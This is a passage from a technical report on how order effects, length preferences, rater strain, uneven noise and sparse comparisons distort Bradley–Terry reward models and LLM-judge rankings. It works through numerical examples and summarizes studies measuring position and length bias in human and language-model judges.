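In the experiments by Shen, Sharma and Qin, by contrast, reward models mostly kept their rankings after 30% of the labels had been flipped at random. The effects of random flips on any given feature largely cancel out, whereas the added pairs all shifted the reward in the same direction. The added pairs also had a large effect partly because filtering had removed the other examples of the format, leaving hardly any labels to contradict them. The same number of biased pairs would presumably have much less effect in a dataset with thousands of bold responses on both the winning and the losing side.

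Public leaderboards estimate voters' preference for longer answers directly. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates language models by human votes, adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, one each for differences in length, headers, list items and bold text. It estimates their coefficients together with the ratings and reports that people prefer longer and more formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses the same approach for votes on Compar:IA, a French site for comparing language models.

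Leaderboards can separate the effect of length from skill because each model has one rating but writes answers of many lengths. When the same two models meet repeatedly, their ratings stay fixed while the length difference changes, so we can estimate from the votes how much length matters. A reward model can't learn from this contrast because it rates single responses, each with a fixed length. Even on leaderboards the separation is imperfect, because a model's longer answers may also be its more careful ones, so *What Wins a Vote?* warns against treating the length-adjusted rating as pure skill.

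### When raters share a state of mind

The same argument covers influences from beyond the screen, such as the rater's own state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who work under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The strain might come from reading a lot of disturbing material.

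Their calculation starts with two responses that rested raters would choose equally often. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and, in those labels, makes raters choose the comforting response 15 percentage points more often. The overall rate for that response rises by 20% of 15 points, from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry fit converts 53% into a reward gap of about 0.12.

That gap is too small to overturn the concise router answer's lead of 0.4, but it matters if it recurs. If raters lean the same way in every conversation about distress, the reward model can learn to add about 0.12 to any comforting response there. Hiring more raters to work under the same conditions doesn't help, because the average stays at 53%.

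Shared conditions can also make raters' judgments correlated, which is a separate problem. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast this with states that vary independently around a stable preference, whose effects tend to average out. The averaging is incomplete because, as with display order, symmetric variation keeps each pair's winner but still shrinks the fitted gap.

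The whole argument is still a hypothesis. All the numbers are illustrative, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where people review harmful material, rather than from preference labeling. Strain would also cause this problem only if it made raters favor a particular kind of response. If it only made them careless, it would flatten the reward.

### Systematic shifts and random errors

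An order effect is entirely systematic, yet randomizing the order makes it harmless to rankings. This contradicts the rule that systematic effects bias the reward and random ones only add noise. Some experiments with graded labels also appear to contradict the rule, but they need careful reading.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their model extends Bradley–Terry with learned thresholds that divide reward gaps into these levels. They corrupted training labels in two ways and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. One way, which they call systematic shift noise, moved each corrupted label by one level, and the other replaced it with a random level.

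| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy after one-level shifts | Accuracy after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every label did no visible harm, while replacing half of them at random lowered performance by almost nine points. The difference comes from how the labels were changed. Each shifted label was equally likely to move up or down, so the shifts had no overall direction. They also never reversed a winner, since a label of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not −1. Random replacement gives the win to the wrong response three times in seven, so with half the labels replaced, about 21% of those that originally had a winner would favor the wrong response.

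Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the robustness to the learned thresholds, which they say absorb systematic biases. The experiments don't test that claim for a one-way shift, because they used the version of the model whose thresholds are symmetric around zero and so can't represent a constant lean toward one side. The results do show that the share of altered labels doesn't reliably indicate how much damage they do. Neither kind of corruption depended on the responses' features, so neither could teach the model to reward a particular feature.

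A correlation with response features is what turns an effect into bias, and for small effects one can calculate the result. Consider a reward model that can represent the true reward plus a multiple of one feature, and suppose for simplicity that quality is unrelated to that feature. Let d be the difference in the feature between two responses and z the context shift. By the same least-squares approximation as before, the fit adds to the reward, for each unit of the feature,

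average of (z × d) / average of d².

Under a proportional lean, z = γd, so the result is γ. For a fixed bonus c and responses that are 1, 2 and 3 units long, the average of z × d is 4c/3 and the average of d² is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives 2c/3 per unit, which matches the three scores found earlier. When display order is random, z is as likely to be positive as negative whatever d is, so the average of z × d is zero and display order adds no reward.

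Random lapses can fail this test. A judge might read most router pairs carefully but skim a randomly chosen fifth, picking the longer response whenever he skims. Nobody can predict which labels he will get wrong. He picks the concise response in 60% of the pairs he reads carefully and in none of those he skims, so it wins only 48% of the time overall and the padded response ends up with the higher reward.

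### When the longer answer really is better

One objection is that longer answers are often better. If someone asks for a detailed explanation of a tax rule, a reward for length may just reward doing what they asked. The router example assumes that the 0.7 is added to the true rewards, but real labels don't separate the two.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once one knows the prompt and the response's other features. By this standard, length is spurious in a pair where the longer response adds words but no facts. When the longer response wins because it covers more of the question, completeness explains the win, and length is only a sign of completeness. But a reward model can easily learn to reward length instead of completeness, since either one predicts the label in most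 training pairs.

The objection is strongest for prompts that call for long answers. Not all of the 58% or 60% win rate of longer responses should be treated as bias, and penalizing every extra word can also do harm. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a length penalty during training, answers became shorter but also less accurate on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues describe a more selective correction by Bu and colleagues (2025), which adjusts the reward based on an analysis of each prompt.

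But the objection doesn't justify rewarding length on every prompt. Suppose a longer answer is truly better by 0.6 on the half of prompts that ask for detail and worse by 0.2 on the half that ask for something simple. Even judges who make no mistakes would produce labels that favor length by about 0.2 on average. A reward model that learns only this average would reward padding on the simple prompts and undervalue detail on the others.

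A reward model takes the prompt as input, so in principle it can learn when length is useful. To do so, it needs enough labels from each kind of prompt, including simple questions where a short answer is better than a long one. If labels for simple questions are scarce, the model will probably reward length there too, because longer answers were preferred on other prompts.

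## The third view: uneven noise and sparse comparisons can reorder responses

When display order is random, the better response in each pair still wins the majority of judgments. But a reward model has to put many responses on one scale, and it can rank them incorrectly even when the majority is right on every pair. This can happen if the noise is stronger on some pairs than on others, or if judges compare too few of the pairs.

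### When the order is safe

Suppose the rate at which judges choose one response over another follows a single curve that depends only on the true gap between the two. The rate is 50% when the gap is zero and rises as the gap grows. Randomizing the order of responses produces such a curve when the order effect is the same on every pair. Suppose also that judges compare all pairs equally often.

The best Bradley–Terry fit then makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's score is proportional to predicted wins minus actual wins, and this derivative is zero at the best fit. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival and therefore more predicted wins, so the fit ranks responses by total wins.

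Total wins also follow the true order of all the responses, however severe the flattening. The better of two responses beats any third response more often than the worse one does, and it wins most of the direct comparisons between the two.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that ordering by score and ordering by summed win probability agree for any strictly increasing curve. This argument therefore holds beyond the logistic formula, but it requires one curve for all pairs and equal numbers of comparisons.

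### Sparse comparisons

Suppose a judge compares pairs drawn from four responses, shown in random order, with an order effect of 2 on every pair. Response A is truly 3.0 above C, and the judge compares those two directly. B is truly 3.2 above C, but the judge never compares B with A or C. B is linked to them only through comparisons with D, which is 1.6 below B and 1.6 above C.

| Compared pair | True gap | Fitted gap |
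|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3.0 | 1.83 |
| B over D | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| D over C | 1.6 | 0.79 |

The fit reproduces all three choice rates exactly. With C's reward set to zero, A's is 1.83 and B's is 0.79 + 0.79 = 1.58, so B, the best response, ranks second.

The order reverses because flattening doesn't shrink every gap by the same factor. It takes 1.17 off the gap of 3.0 and 0.81 off each gap of 1.6, so B loses 1.62 over its two gaps. If every gap shrank by the same factor, B would stay ahead however many steps separated it from C.

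Collecting more labels on the same three pairs makes the wrong order more likely. The fit puts A ahead about 73% of the time with 100 labels per pair and about 97% of the time with 1,000.

Sparse comparisons also increase ordinary sampling error, which more labels do reduce. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds this error when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The bound for a pair of responses depends partly on the effective resistance between them. If each compared pair is a wire that conducts better the more labels it has, two responses linked only by a long chain of pairs with few labels have high resistance between them. The bound also includes a term for how well connected the whole comparison graph is.

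Counting wins instead of fitting scores wouldn't help here. Without the order effect, A would win 95% of its comparisons and B only 83%, because A's one rival is weak. The Bradley–Terry fit would correct for that and put B first. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when some pairs are missing, ranking by wins and ranking by fitted scores can disagree even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

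The best repair is to compare the missing pairs. If the judge compares A with B as often as the other three pairs, B regains the lead by only 0.02. If the judge compares them half as often, A stays ahead by 0.02. If the judge compares all six pairs equally often, the win-total argument applies and the whole order is correct.

The example also relies on a strong order effect. With an order effect of 0.5, the same chain would reverse only a true lead smaller than about 0.05.

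### Uneven noise

Now suppose judges compare every pair equally often, but the noise differs between pairs. Three responses have true rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Noise shrinks the reward gap to 0.19 of its true size on the two pairs that include the best response, and has no effect on the remaining pair. A small gap shrinks by this factor when the responses are shown in random order and judges pick the first of two equally good responses 95% of the time.

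| Pair | True gap | Log-odds in the labels | Better response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 0.1 | 0.019 | 50.5% |
| Best and worst | 0.2 | 0.038 | 50.9% |
| Middle and worst | 0.1 | 0.100 | 52.5% |

In every pair, the better response wins more than half the time. But in 100 comparisons against each rival, the best response gets 101.4 wins on average, while the middle one gets 102.0. The fitted scores are 0.027 for the middle response, 0.019 for the best and −0.046 for the worst. The middle response ranks first because its advantage over the worst is much easier to see than the best response's advantage over either rival.

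With equally spaced rewards, the order changes only if the factor falls below 0.25, which takes very uneven noise. The order changes more easily when the top two rewards are close. If the best response leads the middle one by only 0.02 and the middle one leads the worst by 0.2, any factor below 0.77 is enough. This mistake does little harm by itself, because the top two responses are nearly equal.

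Noise could plausibly be strongest around the best response. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The best answer might correct a subtle factual error that takes ten minutes to check, while another is only better organized than the worst. Judges who don't check will split almost evenly on whether the best answer beats the better-organized one, but they will agree that the better-organized one beats the worst. A standard reward model treats an even split as evidence that the responses are close in value, even when the difference is hidden.

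Xing also analyses an experiment that gives some idea of how much sensitivity varies between people. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answers were known. One step of difference between the bars moved the log-odds by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. That sixfold range is slightly wider than the unevenness in the example. This variation would reorder responses only if the less sensitive people judged different pairs from the more sensitive ones, since random assignment gives every pair the same mix of judges. The order effect might also vary from pair to pair, but that would have to be measured.

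### Inconsistent loops and the projection

Xing shows that a single set of scores can reproduce the observed choice rates if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If such scores exist, the log-odds at each step are the difference between two scores, and these differences cancel around the loop. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, all paths between two responses give the same total, so one can pick a reference response and score every other response by summing the log-odds along any path between the two.

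The three responses above fail this test. Going from the best to the middle to the worst and back to the best gives

0.019 + 0.100 − 0.038 = 0.081.

No set of scores can reproduce this surplus, so the fit removes it by subtracting 0.027 from each step. This changes the best response's lead over the middle one from 0.019 to −0.008, so the middle response now scores higher.

The equal split follows from the least-squares approximation for small log-odds, which Xing describes as a projection onto the log-odds that some set of scores could produce. This approximation gives more weight to frequently compared pairs, so a rarely compared pair absorbs more of the surplus. If judges compared the best and middle responses about 1.7 times as often as the other pairs, the best response would stay first. The winner can therefore depend on how often each pair is compared, even when every judge behaves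 the same way.

Xing's own example uses larger differences. Judges choose the best response over each of the other two 60% of the time, but they choose the middle one over the worst 88% of the time. The fit again ranks the middle response first. The approximation is less accurate for log-odds this large, but Xing solves the equations exactly and finds the same reversal.

A ranking can be correct even when the loop is nonzero. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model judges with a constant order effect. It proves that if judges compare three responses with one another and the order effect isn't zero, the choice rates averaged over both orders almost never fit a single set of scores. The ranking can still be correct, by the win-total argument. The paper adds that the misfit may be small, because the flattening can be close to a rescaling.

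Consistent loops don't guarantee a correct order. The chain from B to D to C to A passes a loop check because it has no loops to check. A preference proportional to length also passes, because it acts exactly like extra reward.

### Averaging over hidden context

In voting theory, ranking by win totals is called Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses it to describe what happens when a reward model averages over hidden context. Hidden context here means anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, which instructions they followed or a mistake they made.

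They prove that with unlimited labels and uniformly sampled pairs, a sufficiently flexible fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance of being chosen over the alternatives. This ranking agrees with a ranking by average utility over all the hidden contexts if the variation around each response's average utility is independent and has the same distribution for every response (under a mild technical condition). If some responses have more variable utilities than others, the rankings can differ even when the majority is right on every pair, as in the table above.

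One of their simulations has options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upward, the utility is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average is still the number. The learned reward closely followed Borda count instead of average utility. A judge picks option 0.9 only half the time, whether the alternative is option 0.7 or option 0.1. Calculating the Borda counts gives options with average utilities of 0.8 to 1 the same scores as options with utilities of roughly 0.35 to 0.45.

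They also trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The hidden instruction changed which responses scored highest, though here the two groups of annotators did apply different standards.

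One defense of the standard fit is that Borda count is a reasonable way to combine conflicting opinions. Using average utility instead gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues accept can be dangerous. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) treat Borda and Bradley–Terry scores as two of several possible targets, and cite work in social choice theory for the view that no ranking method is best by every standard.

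This defense works when the hidden context is a difference of opinion, but much less well when it is a display slot or a lapse in attention. A response should not rank lower merely because its advantages were hard to notice. Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. If the worst response in the earlier example were removed, the best one would return to first place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure using only comparisons can recover the order of average utility in every case. Xing reaches a similar result for uneven attention. Even if judges have no leanings, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each compared pair can fit the choice rates perfectly, given suitable attention factors. So if judges never compare A with B directly, the labels may be compatible with either order.

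### The Chatbot Arena test

Xing tested real votes for inconsistent loops, using 57,477 contests between 64 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the total, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group of these had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, and Xing used only that group.

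The test measures how much of the variation in log-odds is cyclic, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce it. Sampling error creates some cyclic variation even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the best-fitting scores for comparison. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. It was 4.2% in the real votes, with a p-value of 0.008.

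The result depends somewhat on how the data are handled. With a minimum of 50 votes per pair instead of 100, the p-value is 0.046, and with a minimum of 200 it is 0.008. When ties count as half a win for each side, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the effect is no longer significant if the test also includes pairs with fewer votes. Xing argues that ties dilute the signal with uninformative labels. That may be right, but many ties presumably mean that the two answers were equally good, and the evidence for cycles would be more convincing if it didn't depend on excluding them.

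The cause of the cycles is also unclear. The votes combine many prompts and many voters, so a cycle could appear even if every voter were attentive. For example, one model might beat a second mainly on coding questions while the second beats a third mainly on creative writing. The analysis also covers only the pairs that the site chose to show. Xing therefore treats the result as consistent with uneven attention but not as proof of it.

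The main reply to the third view is that this misfit is tiny. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing's rough correction for sampling error reduces the loss to about 0.0013. Under Xing's formula, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in a pair's log-odds, or two percentage points in a choice rate near 50%. An error of that size would mostly risk reordering models that were almost tied.

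This reply is convincing for large gaps but weaker for small ones, because average misfit gives little information about which pairs are fitted badly. In the example with rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the fit loses only about 0.00013 bits per label, a tenth of the corrected Arena figure, yet it puts the wrong response first. In the chain of sparse comparisons, the loss is exactly zero.

### One pair per prompt

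Each model in the Arena data appears in hundreds of comparisons, but most preference datasets compare each response only once. If every prompt has a single pair of responses, its comparison graph is a single link, with no loops that could be inconsistent and no chains along which errors could build up.

The third view still matters because shared features connect the prompts. Suppose some training pairs differ only in accuracy and others only in clarity. Judges notice every difference in clarity, but they check facts so rarely that gaps in accuracy count for only 0.19 of their true size in their labels. The majority is right on every pair, so the reward model learns that both qualities are good, but it gives accuracy only 0.19 of its proper weight.

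Now take two new responses, one of which gains 0.5 from better accuracy and loses 0.2 from poorer clarity. Its true lead is 0.3. The reward model credits it with 0.095 for accuracy, subtracts 0.2 for clarity and ranks it about 0.1 behind. The result looks like a reward shift toward clarity, although no judge valued clarity at more than it was worth. *Uneven noise can therefore turn into bias when its strength depends on what kind of difference the judges are looking at.*

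Shared parameters can reverse the order of responses even when the labels contain no context effects. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for direct preference optimization. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has only one adjustable number, which raises the implied reward of the first response and lowers that of the second by the same amount. Most of the data compare the first response with the third. Because judges rightly prefer the first, training raises its implied reward and therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. The trained policy has a lower average reward than the starting policy.

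A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so it is much less rigid than this. But it still can't score every possible response independently, and Gopalan and colleagues show that when a model can't, uneven pair counts matter for the same reason as in Xing's projection.

Pukdee and colleagues extend the notion of a connected comparison graph to models with shared parameters. For any two reward functions the model could represent, they divide how much the two disagree on the training pairs by how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. When it is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still rank the test responses very differently. If every response has its own score, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. For a linear reward model, it measures how much the training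 pairs vary in the direction where they vary least.

Pukdee and colleagues tried this on real data by training linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed text representations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the correct answers.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average fitted margin | Test accuracy |
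|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity to the test data gave the least accurate models, despite their large margins. Both focus on safety, so they contain few of the differences that matter for general instructions. But connectivity and accuracy were only loosely related. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but gave a slightly more accurate model, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. In simulations with a known reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and sometimes poor when it was high.

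These results concern the error caused by limited labels. Low connectivity should also make systematic distortions more harmful, because a small error on the training pairs can then correspond to a large error on the test responses. A developer who relies on random order to protect the ranking therefore needs training pairs that cover the trade-offs the policy will face, including direct comparisons between accurate but plain answers and clear but careless ones.

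## How symmetric order bias is in measured judges

Randomizing the order of two responses reliably preserves which one wins more often only if coming first helps both equally. If coming first helps long responses more, the labels will favor length even when the order is random.

### When the first slot helps some responses more

Suppose a long and a short response are equally good, but the long one gains 0.8 in log-odds from coming first and the short one gains only 0.2. Judges then choose the long response 69% of the time when it comes first. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.2, so they choose it 45% of the time. If the order is random, the long response wins 57% of the judgments overall. A Bradley–Terry model fit to these judgments gives it a reward 0.28 higher than the short response, even though neither is better.

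The general formula shows where the 0.28 comes from. Let a_A be the advantage that response A gains from coming first, and a_B the advantage that B gains. The log-odds of choosing A are Δ + a_A when A comes first and Δ − a_B when it comes second. One expression covers both cases:

Δ + (a_A − a_B)/2 ± (a_A + a_B)/2,

with a plus sign when A comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. The last term is an ordinary order effect, equal to the average of the two advantages. The middle term has the same sign in both orders, so it adds to the true gap just as a lean toward longer responses would. In the example, the middle term is 0.3 and the average advantage is 0.5. An order effect of 0.5 flattens a small gap by about 6%, which reduces 0.3 to 0.28.

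A short response that is truly better by less than 0.3 would therefore lose to the long one. The concise router answer is better by 0.4, so it would still win, but its fitted lead would be only 0.09.

Bradley–Terry scores can absorb the middle term because it is a difference between two amounts, one for each response. Apart from the flattening, the fit adds half of each response's first-slot advantage (0.4 for long responses and 0.1 for short ones) to its reward. Showing the judge every pair in both orders doesn't reduce this bias, since the calculation already weights the two orders equally.

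An order effect can also vary between pairs without shifting the reward, for instance if judges rely more on the slot when both responses are long. As long as the effect is the same size whichever response comes first, the middle term is zero and the only result is uneven flattening.

A larger order effect flattens the learned reward more, and the flattening is uneven if the effect varies across pairs and judges. The effect shifts the reward only if it depends on which of the two responses is in a given position. Studies of order bias often report a single number that doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

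### How large the bias is in people

The evidence about people is limited but suggests a small effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five annotators compare the same two responses to each prompt. The combined judgments favored Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of that difference came from judgments that one response was only slightly better.

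Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Annotators may favor the response they read last, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The annotators' helpfulness ratings show a similar difference, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This difference would be expected if the second responses were better, but the annotators saw both responses when they rated them, so display order could have influenced the ratings too.

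If display order explains the whole difference, the split among tasks with a winner corresponds to an order effect of about 0.13 toward the second slot. Under random order, even an effect twice that size would shrink a close pair's gap by less than 2%.

The human judgments that Mikhailov and colleagues collected are similarly ambiguous. On every criterion except safety, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of the judgments that weren't ties. Without judgments of the same pairs in the opposite order, one can't tell whether annotators preferred the A responses because they were better or because they came first.

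*MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, reports a position bias of −1.76 for human judges and describes it as minimal. In the same tests, their bias toward longer responses was +12.9%. If the two measures are comparable, length bias, which randomizing the order can't remove, was much larger than position bias.

### How large the bias is in language models

Language models range from showing almost no order bias to choosing one slot nearly every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, the newest released in March 2026. They showed each judge pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%.

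The distance from 50% was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.5 for the median judge and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one slot about 69% of the time. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a distance of 8.3 points, against 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o. Consistent judges could also be biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when asked the same question again, yet both had distances above 10 points.

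These averages understate D, the first-slot preference between equally good responses, because a clear difference in quality often outweighs the slot in an ordinary pair. Liu and colleagues estimated D for their 18 judges and found values from −0.71 to 0.94. Fifteen judges favored the first slot and three favored the second. The median size of D, ignoring direction, was 0.31, which means choosing the favored slot in about 65% of ties. At that median, random order would leave a close pair with about 90% of its gap.

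Three of the 18 had values above 0.9. One was the DeepSeek model that almost always picked the first slot. Its estimate was only 0.94 because the method pulls extreme values toward zero to keep them finite.

The tests by Mikhailov and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures. Their twelve judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. That is a first-slot lead of about 11 points over all pairs. To estimate D from these figures, suppose that a judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent. The chance of choosing the first slot twice, divided by the chance of choosing the second slot twice, is then

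σ(Δ + b)[1 − σ(Δ − b)] / ([1 − σ(Δ + b)]σ(Δ − b)) = e^(2b).

The quality gap cancels out, so the observed ratio of 3.6 gives an order effect of about 0.64 and a D of about 0.31, almost three times the average over all pairs. The estimate is rough because it pools twelve judges and because a language model's repeated verdicts often agree more than independent verdicts would.

Some studies instead count how often a verdict changes after a swap. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, gave eight judges pairs of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The judges changed their verdict after the swap in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most stable judge did so in 24.4%. A judge with no preference for either slot could still change its verdict at random, so this rate doesn't measure slot preference. It also counts changes between a tie and a win.

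### How the bias varies across judges and pairs

Judges differ in which slot they favor. In Liu and colleagues' estimates, Llama-4-Maverick slightly favored the first slot (D = 0.15), while Llama-4-Scout strongly favored the second (D = −0.71). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first response won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, but most of GPT-4.1-mini's on only 17, a count that chance could easily explain.

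The same judge can also switch which slot it favors when the material changes. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models compare texts from two collections: 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often it chose the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs that people rated closest and the quarter they rated furthest apart. The last two columns show how often the judge favored the first slot when its choice changed.

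| Judge | Same choice, closest passages | Same choice, furthest passages | First slot favored, passages | First slot favored, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

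Four of the six judges favored the first slot for passages and the second for essays. If the two collections were pooled, GPT-5.4-mini could appear to have hardly any order bias, even though its bias was strong in each. With random order within each pair, the bias would still cause only flattening, provided that it was the same whichever text came first.

The first two columns show that order bias affects verdicts on close pairs most. The pattern was the same on the essays for all six judges. A constant order effect would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't mean that the effect is larger for close pairs. If the order effect were 2 and the verdicts were independent, a judge would choose the same response in both orders 21% of the time at equal quality, 73% at a quality gap of 3 and 98% at a gap of 6.

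One could test whether a judge's order effect is constant by comparing the ratio that equals e^(2b) in close and distant pairs. If the effect is constant, the ratio should be the same in both groups, even though the total number of changed verdicts differs greatly.

The concentration on close pairs supports the first view in practice. Brocai and Becker counted a changed verdict as a tie and ranked the texts from the combined results. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the passage pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the judges and both collections, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking quality much better than consistency on close pairs did.

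Gemma still couldn't sort texts of middling quality, which matters more when developers compare responses from similar models. The result also comes from educational texts, where some pairs differ widely in quality, and a preference dataset may contain many more pairs of similar quality.

Pairs of identical responses are a cleaner test of slot preference because they have no quality difference. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a Nemotron judge called only 42.3% of such pairs a tie, and on average it favored the first slot. DeepSeek and Qwen judges called 95.8% and 99.6% of them ties, yet both leaned toward the second slot when the responses differed. A judge can therefore pass the identical-response test and still have an order effect on pairs of different responses, perhaps because it recognizes repeated text and answers "tie" without evaluating it.

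### Whether the bias depends on what occupies the slot

None of these studies estimates whether coming first helps a long response more than a short one, or a formatted response more than a plain one. There may be no published estimate of either interaction.

The variation described so far doesn't show that the slot advantage differs between two competing responses, because it comes from things the two responses in a pair share. Mikhailov and colleagues found that position bias varied by language and by criterion, but both responses are in the same language and judges compare them on the same criterion. Brocai and Becker's reversal occurred between collections, not within a pair. In *LLMAdBench*, the average swap error was 33.9% when the advertisements had no label and 28.9% when a label marked them as sponsored, but either both versions in a pair had the label or neither did. These results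 do make it more plausible that content affects the slot advantage.

Showing pairs in both orders is not enough to establish whether order bias is symmetric. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that judgments in both orders separate preference from order bias if the bias is one constant per judge. In this report's notation, the average of A's log-odds in the two orders equals Δ, and half the difference between the two log-odds equals b. If the advantage from order depends on the response, the average instead equals Δ + (a_A − a_B)/2, and the extra term, which is the harmful part of the bias, looks like a true difference in quality.

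Adding length to the model doesn't isolate the interaction either, because Liu and colleagues give each judge one coefficient for position and another for the difference in length, with no term that combines the two. If each extra unit of length raises a response's first-slot advantage by d, the formula splits this effect into two parts. The first is a reward shift of d/2 per unit of length difference, which goes into the length coefficient and can't be distinguished there from an ordinary preference for length. The second makes the order effect grow with the combined length of the two responses.

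Because of this split, any measurement of length bias that weights both orders equally already includes the harmful part of the interaction. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, language-model judges favored the longer response more than people did, by about 0.2 in log-odds. Some of this excess may come from the slot and some from a general preference for length, but both parts affect the reward in the same way.

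Any interaction would have to be even smaller in Norman and colleagues' results. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the length difference and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because even a judge with no length bias should show a positive correlation if longer responses tend to be better, as human choices in other datasets suggest.

A direct experiment could compare order effects in pairs of long responses, pairs of short ones and mixed pairs. With the advantages of 0.8 and 0.2 from the opening example, the order effects would be 0.8 for two long responses, 0.2 for two short ones and 0.5 for mixed pairs. If all three effects were equal, the first-slot advantage would be unlikely to depend on a response's own length. A larger effect for two long responses would be harder to interpret, because judges might rely more on the slot when there is more to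 read, which would help either response equally when it came first.

### What happens when the order is fixed

A fixed order can distort a reward by affecting the judge who makes the labels or a model that later learns from them.

*The Format is the Filter* gives an example of the first. Its judges picked the best of four responses through a series of paired comparisons. Each pair kept the order of the list, so the first response on the list always appeared in the first slot and the last always appeared in the second. Without a position effect, each place on the list should win about 25% of the time. Nemotron selected the first response in 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek selected the last in 44.6%.

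Labels from such a procedure would bias any reward model if list position were related to a feature of the responses. With an order effect of 0.5, for example, the concise router answer would lose most of its comparisons if it always came second. Even a model that scores each response separately would then rank the padded answer higher, because the error is in the labels it was trained on.

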